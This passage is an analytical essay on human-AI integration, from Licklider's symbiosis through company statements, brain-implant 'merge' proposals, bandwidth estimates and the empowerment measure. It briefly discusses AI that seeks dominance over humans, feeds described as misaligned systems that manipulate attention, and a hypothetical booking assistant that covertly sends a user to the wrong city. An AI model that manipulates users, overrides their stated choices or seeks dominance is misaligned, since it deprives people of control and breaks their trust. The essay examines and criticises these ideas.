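# Integrating humans with advanced AI: what AI developers have proposed and what it would require

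## What integration means and where the aim came from

Integrating humans with advanced AI means creating a lasting arrangement in which people and AI systems act together and people still have a part in the result. Computer scientists have proposed such arrangements since 1960, when a computer could fill a room and mostly did calculations. Since 2015, leading AI companies have described their aims in much the same language, speaking of partnership, collaboration, and AI as an extension of the human will. But several of these companies expect to build a different kind of machine, AI that does better than people at most intellectual work.

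Anyone who proposes integration therefore has to explain what people would do in the joint system once the machine is better at the task. For example, a physician might read scans with the help of a program. As long as each catches tumours that the other misses, patients have a reason to want both. If the program improves until it catches everything the physician catches and more, her review adds delay, and she sometimes overrules a correct reading. It may still make sense to include her, perhaps because patients want a person to be accountable for the diagnosis, or because somebody has to decide what to do about it. But these differ from the original reason for including her, and proponents of integration have to state them.

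### The terms

AI outdoes people at a task when it gets better results than the best people who do it. Chess programs reached that point in the 1990s, and people kept playing chess. The debate about integration concerns AI that outdoes people across much or all of intellectual work. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. But integration becomes difficult well before that, as soon as AI gets better than people at whatever gave them their role.

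Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its principals, the people or bodies it acts for, intend or value. Human agency is people's effective ability to form their own aims and to shape what happens to them, individually and collectively. One can exist without the other. For example, a well-aligned system might run a man's finances, housing and medical care exactly as he would wish but leave him with nothing to decide.

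Augmentation is using AI to help a person do a task better, with the person still doing part of it. Automation is having AI do the task in the person's place. The same software can be used for either without modification. For example, a physician who checks her own reading of a scan against a program's reading is augmenting her work, while a hospital that sends out the program's reading without involving a physician has automated the task.

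### Licklider's interim

The best-known early statement of the aim is *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960). His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva feeds inside the fig, so neither species can do without the other. Licklider hoped that human brains and computers would become as closely coupled, and that together they would think in ways no brain had managed alone.

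Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two kinds of system that already existed. In the first, which he called "mechanically extended man", a phrase borrowed from the engineer J. D. North, a person supplied the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, and the machine only extended the person's arm or eye. In the second, a few operators stayed on to do whatever engineers had failed to automate, and they helped the machine more than it helped them. Licklider said these systems had "started out to be fully automatic but fell short of the goal". A partnership could easily become a system of this second kind if the only jobs left to people are the ones a machine cannot do yet.

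His evidence for the partnership was a record he kept in the spring and summer of 1957 of what he did during the hours he considered work. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs, and teaching an assistant how to plot them. He once needed to compare six experimental results on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures and then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He was also embarrassed to find that he had been choosing problems largely by whether the clerical work was manageable.

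Licklider based the 85 per cent figure on observing only himself, which he admitted was a poor sample, so it deserves little weight. Even if a better sample confirmed it, the figure would be a good reason to give the clerical work to a machine, but not a reason for a person to keep the other 15 per cent. The only reason for that was that no machine in 1960 could do it.

Licklider divided the work accordingly. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also step in when something very improbable happened, because such events are collectively too likely to ignore. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations, draw graphs and do the routine work between decisions. It would also attempt some diagnosis and pattern-matching, in a secondary role.

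He based this division on a comparison of abilities. People are flexible and do many things in parallel, but slowly and with a lot of noise, while computers are fast and exact but limited by their programs. The division lasts only as long as the comparison holds, and parts of it are already out of date. For example, one of the human jobs was to remember that somebody had done relevant work around 1947, and roughly which journal had printed it. People now use search engines for that.

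Setting goals looks like a more lasting role for people. Licklider assigned it to them without qualification in his summary, but in the body of the paper he wrote that they would do it "of course, at least in the early years". He did not say who would do it later. He also saw that real-time cooperation would require computers that could work from a stated goal. Programmers told computers which steps to take, whereas people usually tell each other what to achieve and leave the method open. Licklider treated this as a language problem. It is also an alignment problem, because a machine that chooses its own method could interpret the goal in a way nobody intended.

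A second reason for the partnership was speed. Licklider thought a military commander should not count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision, and so could not wait a week for a programmer to prepare the problem and a computer to print twenty feet of numbers. But once a machine can make the decision alone, the same time limit becomes a reason to leave the commander out.

Licklider thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the human brain in most functions then considered exclusively human. He conceded the distant future to them, partly to avoid a quarrel with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence. He proposed symbiosis for the interim and gave people no part in what came after it. A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He reckoned that this left about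 five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500", he added, and he expected those years to be the most creative in human history.

### Engelbart's system

Two years later, Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) focused on the human side. Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute now best known for the computer mouse, wrote it for the Air Force's research office. He wanted to make people better at approaching, understanding and solving complex problems, and he had diplomats, lawyers and designers in mind as much as scientists.

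His main illustration is an architect working at a three-foot-wide screen with a computer called the architect's "clerk". The architect, who already has several layouts in mind, sketches an excavation into a hillside, specifies walls and floors, and views each result from any angle. The computer calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. It also simulates the daily movements of the building's users to find where they will crowd each other. The architect does the designing throughout, and does it better because he can see consequences he would otherwise have to calculate or guess.

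The second part of Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* treats a trained person and that person's language, methods and tools as a single system to be improved. Engelbart divided the system's processes into those that happen entirely within the person, those that a tool carries out without human intervention, and those that combine the two. Someone writing a short memo may plan and word it in her head, then use a machine to print and distribute it. For a long memo, she needs paper even to plan. Both tasks require an ability to call up the right step at the right time. Engelbart called this the executive capability and attributed it to a mixture of habit, strategy, intuition and learned method.

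Because the parts depend on one another, a change in one can spread to the others. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a stylus that would copy passages from old drafts as the writer swept it along the line. This would directly reduce retyping, but it would also change how she works. If she can rearrange text easily, she can write down ideas in any order and sort them later, which lets her manage a more complicated argument. Engelbart also tried making writing harder by tying a pencil to a brick, which tired the arm and made writing slower, larger and less precise. This led him to suggest that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept different records and organised itself differently. The experiment supports only the claim about writing, and Engelbart presented the larger idea as a hypothesis.

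Engelbart concluded that the added intelligence belongs to the system as a whole. He accepted the term "intelligence amplification" on the understanding that the system shows more of what can be called intelligence than an unaided human could, while the person's native intelligence does not increase.

That standard compares the system with a person working alone. Licklider made the same comparison when he predicted that the partnership would perform intellectual operations much more effectively than "man alone". In 1962 no other comparison was very interesting. But if a machine is capable enough to pass this test alone, a system that includes it can pass even when the person contributes nothing. Neither founding definition requires complementarity, a stricter test in which a human and an AI together must do better than either alone.

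Engelbart gave the person a more definite role than a share of the work. In his framework, human purpose and will govern the process. The key decision that solves a problem comes from the human's own understanding, and everything the system does before then serves to build that understanding. The framework would therefore exclude a solution that works but that the person cannot follow. The definition itself does not cover what someone should do when the machine's solution is better than any she could come to understand.

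### The companies take up the aim

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and pledges of $1 billion. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it believed AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and be distributed as broadly and evenly as possible. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the text that day with the phrase "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording a day later. The copy now on OpenAI's site lacks "safely", so it limits the spread of AI only to what is feasible, not to what is safe.

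"Extension" differs from symbiosis and is closer to what Licklider called the mechanically extended man, in which the person provides the direction and the machine serves as a longer arm. Yet in the same announcement, the founders expected AI, in the extreme case, to reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task. Those tasks include forming a plan and working out what one wants in an unfamiliar situation. The founders did not explain how a system that does these things as well as its user remains an extension of that user's will, or what the user would then be doing. They also wrote of individual wills, but people's wills conflict, and the announcement gives no procedure for resolving those conflicts or for making decisions that a society has to take as a whole.

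In June 2016, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, published an essay in Slate titled "The Partnership of the Future", as ASU News' *In the news* (2016) reported. He called the picture of humans competing with robots unsettling and wrote, "Ultimately, it's not going to be about human vs. machine," as quoted in 9News' *Microsoft's Nadella says 'A.I. must guard against bias'*. In his account, people would bring creativity, empathy, emotion, physicality and insight, while AI would reason over large amounts of data and recognise patterns faster. Two months later, in O'Reilly's *Intelligent agents, augmented reality, and the future of productivity* (2016), he described his view as augmentation, "the race with the machine".

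Like the 1960 argument, this one relies on humans and machines having different strengths, but the list of human strengths is new. Computers had long since taken over calculation and retrieval, which left people mostly feeling and judgment. Nadella also offered rules. According to Dice's *Microsoft CEO* (2016), he wanted AI to assist humanity, be transparent, be efficient without destroying people's dignity, protect privacy, guard against bias, and be accountable, meaning that humans can undo what an algorithm does. The last rule comes nearest to addressing the case in which the machine is better, because it lets humans undo the machine's decisions however capable it is. But it covers only harm that people can recognise and reverse. A person who undoes the decisions of a system with better judgment than her own will also often make things worse, so people need some account of when to use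 this power.

In September 2016 Google and four other technology companies launched the Partnership on AI, a non-profit for developing good practice, as eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016) reported. When the research institute Data & Society (2017) joined the following May, one of the Partnership's seven themes was "Collaborations Between People and AI Systems". The Partnership on AI's *About Us* describes systems that augment people's perception, cognition and problem-solving. Its examples are modest: AI that helps physicians reach accurate diagnoses sooner, and AI that helps drivers avoid crashes.

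The research agenda that goes with them is more specific than anything in the OpenAI or Nadella statements. Researchers should find ways for people to see what a system understands about a situation and how confident it is, work out how to coordinate human and machine contributions to a problem, and enable AI systems to work with people "to resolve uncertainties about human goals". This last item departs from the 1960 scheme, in which people already have their goals when the machine starts work. Here the goals are partly unclear at the start, and people and AI systems clarify them together.

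The Partnership on AI listed automation separately from collaboration, under labour and the economy, where the concern is that some kinds of work will "become less needed". A diagnostic program that helps physicians therefore falls under collaboration until hospitals need fewer physicians, when it falls under labour. The themes do not cover the transition between the two, when somebody has to decide whether the physician stays and why. The Partnership on AI later produced a framework of 36 questions about human-AI collaboration and tried it on seven cases, including virtual assistants, mental-health chatbots and tutoring systems. The framework is useful for describing an existing collaboration, but not for deciding whether it should continue after the AI has surpassed its human partner.

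| Who and when | What the system joins | The human's role | If the machine is better at the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licklider, 1960 | A person and a computer, dissimilar and closely coupled | Sets goals, forms hypotheses, judges results, handles improbable cases | Symbiosis was for an interim of 10 or 500 years; no role after that |
| Engelbart, 1962 | A trained person with language, methods and tools | Understands the problem and makes the key decision | Unsettled by the definition, which compares the system only with an unaided person |
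| OpenAI, 2015 | AI and each individual's will | Supplies the will | Expects AI to match people at virtually every intellectual task; names no role for them then |
| Nadella of Microsoft, 2016 | Human creativity, empathy and judgment with machine computation | Contributes those qualities and stays accountable | People can undo what AI does; no rule for when they should |
| Partnership on AI, by 2017 | Human perception, cognition and problem-solving with AI | Shares the problem-solving and helps to clarify the goals | Becomes a question about jobs, under a separate theme |

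### Five views

Writers on the subject still trace the aim to the two texts of the 1960s. Piumsomboon (2026), in *Self++*, a design for AI assistance in virtual and augmented reality, starts from them and asks how people can benefit from delegation without losing authorship of what they do. Writers agree less on what the AI is. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, finds that advocates of "hybrid intelligence" waver between treating AI as a tool that extends human plans and as an agent in its own right, and objects that talk of collaboration overlooks cases in which one side gains at the other's expense. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, prefer to treat AI as a component of the user's own cognition, because it already shapes what people attend to before they deliberate. They argue that engineers cannot achieve alignment by constraining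 the machine alone, and have to design the human and the AI as one system. This is more a proposal about where to draw a boundary than a finding, but it matters because it is much harder for people to check something that has become part of how they think than to put down a tool or bargain with an agent.

The main proposals for integration fall into five groups. Some people think humans should merge with AI, by brain implant or by other means, until the two no longer act as separate parties, as Altman argued in his 2017 essay "The Merge". Others want AI to remain an extension of each person, so that everyone has powerful AI that serves their own aims. A third group expects advanced AI to be a separate agent and wants to make it a partner that learns what people want and works with them towards it. A fourth would have AI do most of the work while people keep the decisions about goals and limits.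 A fifth would limit AI's lead over people, because they think no arrangement will last if AI gets too far ahead.

The name "Cooperative AI", with capitals, can cause confusion because it refers to a specific research programme, which Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out in a 2020 paper. The programme studies how humans and machines can improve their joint welfare. It overlaps most with the idea of AI as a cooperating partner and is narrower than the general aim of integration.

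## The view that people should merge with AI

Licklider expected people and computers to be partners only until machines could work without human help. Some people accept that forecast but propose merging with AI so that humans still have a role afterwards. Sam Altman made the best-known case for this in his 2017 essay *The Merge*.

### Altman's argument

Altman claimed that the merge is already under way. In his view, phones control what people do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. These products change people, who then improve the products, a process he called co-evolution. He doubted that anyone could stop it, because he thought scientists eventually achieve whatever the laws of physics allow. He wrote that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces will all happen unless humanity destroys itself first.

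Altman then argued that two species will fight if both want something only one can have, in this case to be the dominant species "on the planet and beyond". He concluded that everyone should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", and that a merge is probably the best case. Otherwise humans would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) Most guesses he heard in Silicon Valley put the merge between 2025 and 2075. He thought it would probably come sooner than most people expected, and he asked for worldwide coordination to prepare for it.

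The argument depends on the AI wanting to dominate. Altman did not explain why it would, and alignment researchers are trying to build AI that does not. If they succeed, nobody needs a merge to prevent this conflict. If they fail, it is hard to see how a merge would help, because connecting someone's brain to a system that wants to dominate her gives the system access to her brain without changing its aims. A team whose members all care about each other has to include AI that cares about people, which is what Altman hoped to get from the merge.

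Altman also defined the merge loosely. People could plug electrodes into their brains, he wrote, or "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". But close friends can still want different things. Only a merge that left humans and AI with a single set of aims would rule out the conflict he feared, and that kind of merge would also change people the most.

There is also a tension between saying that nobody can stop superhuman AI and asking the whole world to coordinate. If governments can coordinate on a merge, perhaps they can coordinate on holding AI back, and OpenAI itself has since called for limits. Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Hoover Institution, replied to this argument in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* in early 2024. He argued that hard limits would require governments to police the distribution of software by force anywhere in the world, to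 put every AI data centre under a global institution, or to destroy them. He expected a merge to result from countless separate decisions, with little direction from above.

### Keeping up, and staying involved

Elon Musk's version of this view focuses on how fast people can communicate with computers. He started Neuralink in 2016 to make brain-computer interfaces, devices that let a computer read signals from the brain or send signals to it. According to Stanford's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse*, he wanted a high-throughput connection to human brains so that society could keep pace with AI. In this view, people fall behind machines largely because they think faster than they can speak or type.

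Ball also wanted people to keep up, but he expected them to use wearable devices more than surgery. His examples were headphones that already filter what the wearer hears and headbands that pick up the brain's electrical activity through the skull. He thought everyone would soon direct about ten AI workers, then a hundred, then a thousand, and that augmenting the brain was probably the only way to cope with their output. He admitted that nobody knows whether such devices would let people keep pace. He added in a later essay, according to the Alexander Hamilton Institute's summary, that a merge might preserve a role for human labour and tie the interests of humans and AI together. He has since defended human primacy on other grounds.

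Ilya Sutskever came reluctantly to the idea that people should merge with AI. He was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and then founded Safe Superintelligence, as *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) recounts. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he imagined every person having an AI that does their bidding. The AI earns money for its owner, argues for the owner's interests in politics, and sends a short report, to which the owner replies, "Great, keep it up." Sutskever worried that this person is no longer a participant, which he called a precarious place to be.

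His solution, which he said he did not like, was for people to become part AI through "some kind of Neuralink++". A person would then understand whatever the AI understood, because the understanding would pass between them "wholesale".

This is a better argument than Altman's. Altman wanted a merge to prevent a war between humans and AI, whereas Sutskever took it as a precondition that the first very powerful systems already care about sentient life. He suggested merging because even when an AI is friendly, there is still a problem if its owner has stopped following what it does. But his version requires a device that conveys understanding, which is much harder to build than one for typing without hands.

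### What the devices can do

Existing devices are mostly for typing or moving a cursor. In 2017 the record for typing by brain implant was 8 words a minute, and reaching it had taken researchers a decade of work with paralysed volunteers, according to MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk promises human-to-human telepathy. Don’t believe it*. One of those volunteers, Dennis DeGray, later reached 18 words a minute by imagining he was writing by hand. More recently, two people with paralysis reached up to 22 words a minute using an implant to operate a keyboard, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. That is close to the average person's texting speed.

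Decoding speech is faster than typing with the keyboard, but less accurate. A table in Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors* lists a 2023 implant that decoded attempted speech at 78 words a minute, with one word in four wrong. The keyboard reached 22 words a minute with an error rate of 1.6 per cent.

Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes. Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023) reported that the company was looking for its first volunteer that year. Noland Arbaugh, who received an implant, types by steering a cursor, and Live in the Future reports his speed as roughly 40 words a minute. This figure is less reliable than the others because it has no accompanying error rate and does not come from a published trial. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* reports that Neuralink has also tested imagined handwriting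 with him.

Implants with more electrodes have not always produced more words. The 78-word speech implant had 253 electrodes, a quarter as many as the N1. The comparison is rough because the systems do different things, but it suggests that the choice of signal and the decoding software matter at least as much as the number of electrodes. MIT's *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) makes a similar point about a paralysed monkey that walked again in 2016 with the help of a stimulating probe. It credits machine learning that decoded the monkey's brain activity in real time, rather than better electrodes.

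Merge Labs takes its name from the idea of merging with AI. *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman’s New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs* quotes the company's website, which describes plans to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes" and to send and receive information by means such as ultrasound, without putting an implant into brain tissue. The company has not yet reported any typing speeds.

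OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was joining Merge Labs' first funding round. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) lists Altman among the co-founders "in a personal capacity", alongside the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, and says OpenAI will work with the company on AI models for science. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites Bloomberg's figure of $252 million for the round, and TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman* gives a reported valuation of about $850 million. OpenAI justified the investment by saying that technology becomes more useful each time people gain a more direct way to express what they want, and did not repeat the argument about rival species.

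Interfaces that stay outside the brain tissue have so far been very slow. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested a commercial interface that needs no implant and found that it carried 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second, while an ordinary mouse carried 4.8 to 6.4. Merge Labs may do far better with a different method, but its interface would have to be ten times as fast as that device just to match a mouse.

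### The bandwidth argument in numbers

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, while the senses gather at least a billion. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that Zheng and Meister reached the lower figure by averaging over activities such as speaking, reading, typing, memorising digits and solving Rubik's cubes.

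The estimate of 10 bits a second counts only what changes the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a typist, for whom pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not. The estimate therefore measures how fast people choose and leaves out most of what their muscles and senses are doing.

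Other estimates are higher. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites about 39 bits a second for speech across 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading. Part of the difference probably comes from how much each method assumes the listener could have guessed, since a predictable word carries little information. All of the estimates are far below the speed of a computer connection. Meister concluded in Scientific American that even with his brain wired to a computer, Musk could not communicate with it any faster than he could by telephone.

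The table compares people, implants and AI on one scale. It assumes five characters to a word and one bit to a character, that people speak at 150 words a minute, and that a language model writes 75 words a second. One bit to a character is reasonable for English because context makes much of the text predictable. The model's speed is a round number for illustration, and real systems can be several times slower or faster.

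| Channel | Words a minute | Bits a second | Where the speed comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant, typing, 2017 | 8 | 0.7 | MIT Technology Review |
| Implant, attempted finger typing | 22 | 1.8 | Scientific American |
| Implant, attempted speech | 78 (58.5 correct) | 6.5 (4.9) | Live in the Future |
| Ordinary speech | 150 | 12.5 | Assumption |
| Reading | 238 | 19.8 | Xie and Alanwar |
| One language model | 4,500 | 375 | Assumption |

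Suppose the model takes two minutes to write a 9,000-word plan for a company, and a manager has to read it and answer in 100 words. She takes about 38 minutes to read the plan and 40 seconds to speak her answer. A perfect implant that transmitted her answer instantly would save her those 40 seconds, less than 2 per cent of the total time. Someone who cannot speak or move would otherwise spend four and a half minutes answering through the 22-word-a-minute implant, so the saving would be larger and matter a good deal more, but reading the plan would still take about 38 minutes.

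The example assumes that she has to read and understand the whole plan before she answers. If she read only a 300-word summary, speaking would take up about a third of her time and the implant would look more useful, but the model would have chosen what she sees. The comparison also involves only one model, whereas Ball expected each person to have a thousand AI workers.

An implant would not speed up reading, because reading speed is limited by how fast a person can understand the text. The eyes already deliver far more information than a reader can use, so extra input would have to wait. *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported*, from The Intrinsic Perspective, concludes from research on this limit that telepathy with machines would be "a rather useless product".

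That goes a little too far, because every measurement so far comes from people acting through their bodies. Jiang leaves open whether the brain forms plans or meanings faster than people express them in speech and action. Musk's argument depends on the brain doing so. Jiang gives some reasons to doubt that the difference is orders of magnitude. For example, mammals' brains differ several thousandfold in volume but keep much the same rhythms, possibly because they all control muscles that work at similar speeds.

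Matt Angle, whose company Paradromics makes implants and so stands to benefit, defends fast interfaces on other grounds. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* he compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate only a few characters long. He adds that people care about experience as well as output. No sighted person would swap her sight for a spoken description, even one containing all the information she needed to act. These are good reasons to build better implants for people who are paralysed or blind, but they do not support Musk's case. Angle concedes this when he writes that a device with complete access to someone's thoughts could send everything she wants to do through a 100-bit-a-second modem from 1959.

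### What the person would add

Even a perfect two-way link between a person and an AI would leave open what the person would contribute. If a physician overrules correct readings from a more accurate program, an implant would let her do so faster, but it would not make her objections any better.

Ball's answer was that much of what people know is tacit, meaning that they can use it but could not write it down, and that an AI system with access to the brain might draw on it. That would be a real contribution but an odd kind of partnership, since the person would be supplying material for decisions, perhaps without noticing, and not making them. Any form of integration, with or without a brain link, raises the question of whether people still have something to add beside much stronger AI.

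Sutskever could say that he promised only that a person would be involved in the decision, not that the decision would be better. But it is unclear how she could receive the AI's understanding wholesale. If the system simplifies that understanding to fit an ordinary human mind, she is getting the short report again by a different route. If the device enlarges her mind to hold all of it, most of the thinking happens in the part that engineers added. She would also be judging the AI's reasons with an understanding that the AI had supplied, so she might feel fully involved and have no independent way to notice a mistake.

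### Who else has access

A device that reads intentions from the brain also picks up other information. Jiang lists fatigue, emotion, attention, and actions that a person prepares and then cancels. A speech implant has to separate the words someone is trying to say from words she is reading silently, imagining or suppressing. Whoever operates the device could learn all of this. MIT's essay warns that people could "forfeit sovereignty over the mind", and Ball asked what a subpoena or a warrant would look like once such records exist. This was part of why he wanted stronger legal protection for personal data.

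Altman's own essay gives some reason to worry about merging, because it describes the influence of algorithms that reached him only through a screen. He wrote that he had a very hard time resisting what they pushed him to do, and that he had become addicted to the internet before he made an effort to stop.

One safeguard is for the system to output nothing until the user has confirmed it. Jiang argues that decoded brain activity becomes communication only when the user selects, recognises and authorises it. But confirming takes attention, which people are short of. A system that guesses what its user wants and acts on the guess will be faster than one that waits for approval, but the user will have less say in what it does. OpenAI expects Merge Labs' devices to benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals, so engineers will have to decide how much guessing to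 allow.

### Whether humanity would survive it

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, objects that a full merge would be a form of extinction. In Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres quotes Altman telling The New Yorker in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge is uploading brains into the cloud, and adding, "I'd love that". Two years later, Altman signed up with Nectome, a startup, to have his brain digitised when he dies. Torres reasons that superintelligent AI cannot become biological, so humans and AI can form one team only if the humans become digital. Digital people would be a different species, Torres argues, so a merge meant to save humanity from extinction would cause it.

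This reading of Altman is too strong. He called uploading the extreme version of the merge, and he also counted friendship with a chatbot as a merge, though Torres says it isn't a true one. According to Torres's article in The Nation, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Altman wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people" and not entities to replace them.

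It is harder to dismiss as an objection to uploading. A defender could say that what matters is whether people survive with their memories and values, not what they are made of. Torres expects uploaded minds to share memories and personality traits until the boundaries between individuals dissolve. If that happened, the people who were supposed to survive would be gone, and the defender's reply would fail by its own standard. But Torres's prediction is a guess about a technology that nobody has, and uploaded people might choose not to share their memories and traits.

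Torres does not object to pacemakers, cochlear implants or electrodes that ease Parkinson's disease, and distinguishes technology that enhances people as human beings from technology that turns them into something else. By that distinction, an implant for typing is clearly acceptable and a mind upload clearly is not. Sutskever's part-AI person is hard to classify, but the strongest argument for merging requires people to become part AI in this way.

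Torres also doubts that most people would get the choice, because the owners of the computers would decide whom to let in. Merge Labs says it wants its devices to be "broadly accessible". But access for everyone would create a problem for people who did not want to merge. Ball thought each individual should decide whether to merge, and hoped that people could refuse for medical, family or religious reasons. He also thought that those who merged would outcompete those who did not, "perhaps comically so", and that governments would eventually have to protect the people who refused, though he was not sure they could.

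## The view that AI should remain an extension of each person

People who refuse to merge with AI could still each have a powerful AI working for them. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all promised something like this since 2025, and none of their versions needs an implant. All three keep the idea in OpenAI's 2015 announcement that AI should extend individual wills. The person sets the goals in each version, but the versions differ over what else the person does and how much the AI may do without asking.

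### What the companies promise

Mark Zuckerberg set out the broadest version of this view in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* on 30 July 2025. He proposed giving everyone a superintelligence that helps them reach their goals, make things, have adventures and become the people they aspire to be. He contrasted this with the aim of others in the industry to automate all valuable work centrally, after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output". In his version, each person decides what their system is for, but he set no limit on what it may then do alone. A system that runs someone's business, answers their letters and picks their investments would still fit his description.

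Zuckerberg also expected the system to know its user deeply, partly through glasses that see what she sees and hear what she hears. Such a system would be useful, but it would also influence what she wants. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) quotes Altman's remark that algorithmic feeds are "the first at-scale misaligned AIs", because feeds built to hold attention keep people scrolling longer than they intended. Meta runs some of the largest feeds, and they are already personalized to each user. An AI that extends its user therefore has to treat her as its principal even when the company operating it would earn more by steering her.

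Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, would restrict AI more. His *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) proposes systems that specialise in particular fields, have "real restrictions on autonomy" and stay subordinate to people. He expects several specialised systems to be easier to contain than one that can do anything. He does not list which decisions the systems must leave to people.

His own examples show how hard it is to set the limits. One is medical diagnosis, where he reports that Microsoft's system solved 85 per cent of the difficult cases published by the New England Journal of Medicine, while doctors solved about 20 per cent at most. He calls this extra support for clinicians. But restricting an AI to medicine does not give doctors a role within medicine, and with those scores it is unclear whether the AI would only be supporting them. Another example hardly seems specialised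 at all. It is a companion for everyone that learns the details of a user's life, gets things done for her and pushes back in her best interests.

Altman's post of 1 May 2026, on augmenting people instead of replacing them, was also about work. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*, he called "jobs doomerism" probably wrong in the long term, because people will find new and more fulfilling things to do. He added that anyone who did not want to work hard would not have to, and could still have an "amazing life of prosperity". This conflicts with the rest of the post. People who choose to live well on what machines produce may be happy, but they are living on the dole Zuckerberg described, even if it is a generous one, and the AI is no longer extending anything they do.

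The following month, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described people's role more specifically (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They wrote that people would set direction, make trade-offs and apply judgment, and that a key long-term role would be "deciding what is worth doing". They rejected automating everything as both unfulfilling and dangerous. Their division of labour resembles Licklider's, except that they did not suggest it might be temporary. But to decide what is worth doing, a person needs some idea of what is possible and what it would involve. If the AI supplies that too, the person is choosing among options that the AI has selected and described.

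Two newer laboratories made collaboration their purpose from the start. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 to build systems that work with people, not only fully autonomous ones. Former staff of Anthropic, xAI and Google founded humans&, which wants AI to help people work with each other as well as with the machine. Both laboratories want people to take part during a task, not only at its start. This is a stronger promise than Zuckerberg's and harder to keep, because every improvement in a model makes it more tempting to let the model finish the task alone.

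### Counting a person's options

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects individual agency to increase significantly. Checking a promise like that, or training an AI to keep it, requires defining what counts as an increase. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a candidate measure called empowerment in 2005. It is the maximum mutual information between a person's actions and later states of the world, which is much narrower than what the companies mean by the word.

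Mutual information is the amount that one thing reveals about another, in bits. If A is what the person does and S is the state of the world some number of steps later, then

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about how things will turn out, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty left after the observer learns what the person did. Empowerment is the highest value of H(S) − H(S | A) over all the ways she might choose her actions from where she is now. It is defined as a maximum because it is meant to measure what she could bring about, whatever her habits are.

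Suppose a traveller can ask a booking assistant for a train to Lyon, Milan, Geneva or Turin, and the assistant always books what she asks for. If she is equally likely to choose each city, an observer has 2 bits of uncertainty about her destination before hearing her request and none afterwards, so her empowerment is 2 bits. Now suppose the assistant saves money by sending her to Lyon when she asks for Geneva and to Milan when she asks for Turin. She can still make four requests, but they lead to only two cities, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If the assistant ignored her and booked one of the four cities at random, she could still end up in any of them, but her empowerment would be zero because her request would not affect where she went.

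So the measure counts control and ignores choices that make no difference, as it should, but it also gives every distinguishable outcome the same weight. An assistant that offered four car parks outside Lyon as extra destinations would therefore raise her from 2 bits to 3. An assistant that swapped the cities round, so that each button always booked one particular wrong city, would leave her at 2 bits. She could still reach any city in principle, but she would end up in the wrong place every time until she worked out the swap. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) contains a formal result of this kind, in which relabelling leaves the mutual information between two variables unchanged, but the success rate of a decoder that tries to read one variable off the other falls to zero. An AI that enlarges a person's options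 therefore also has to behave in ways that person can predict.

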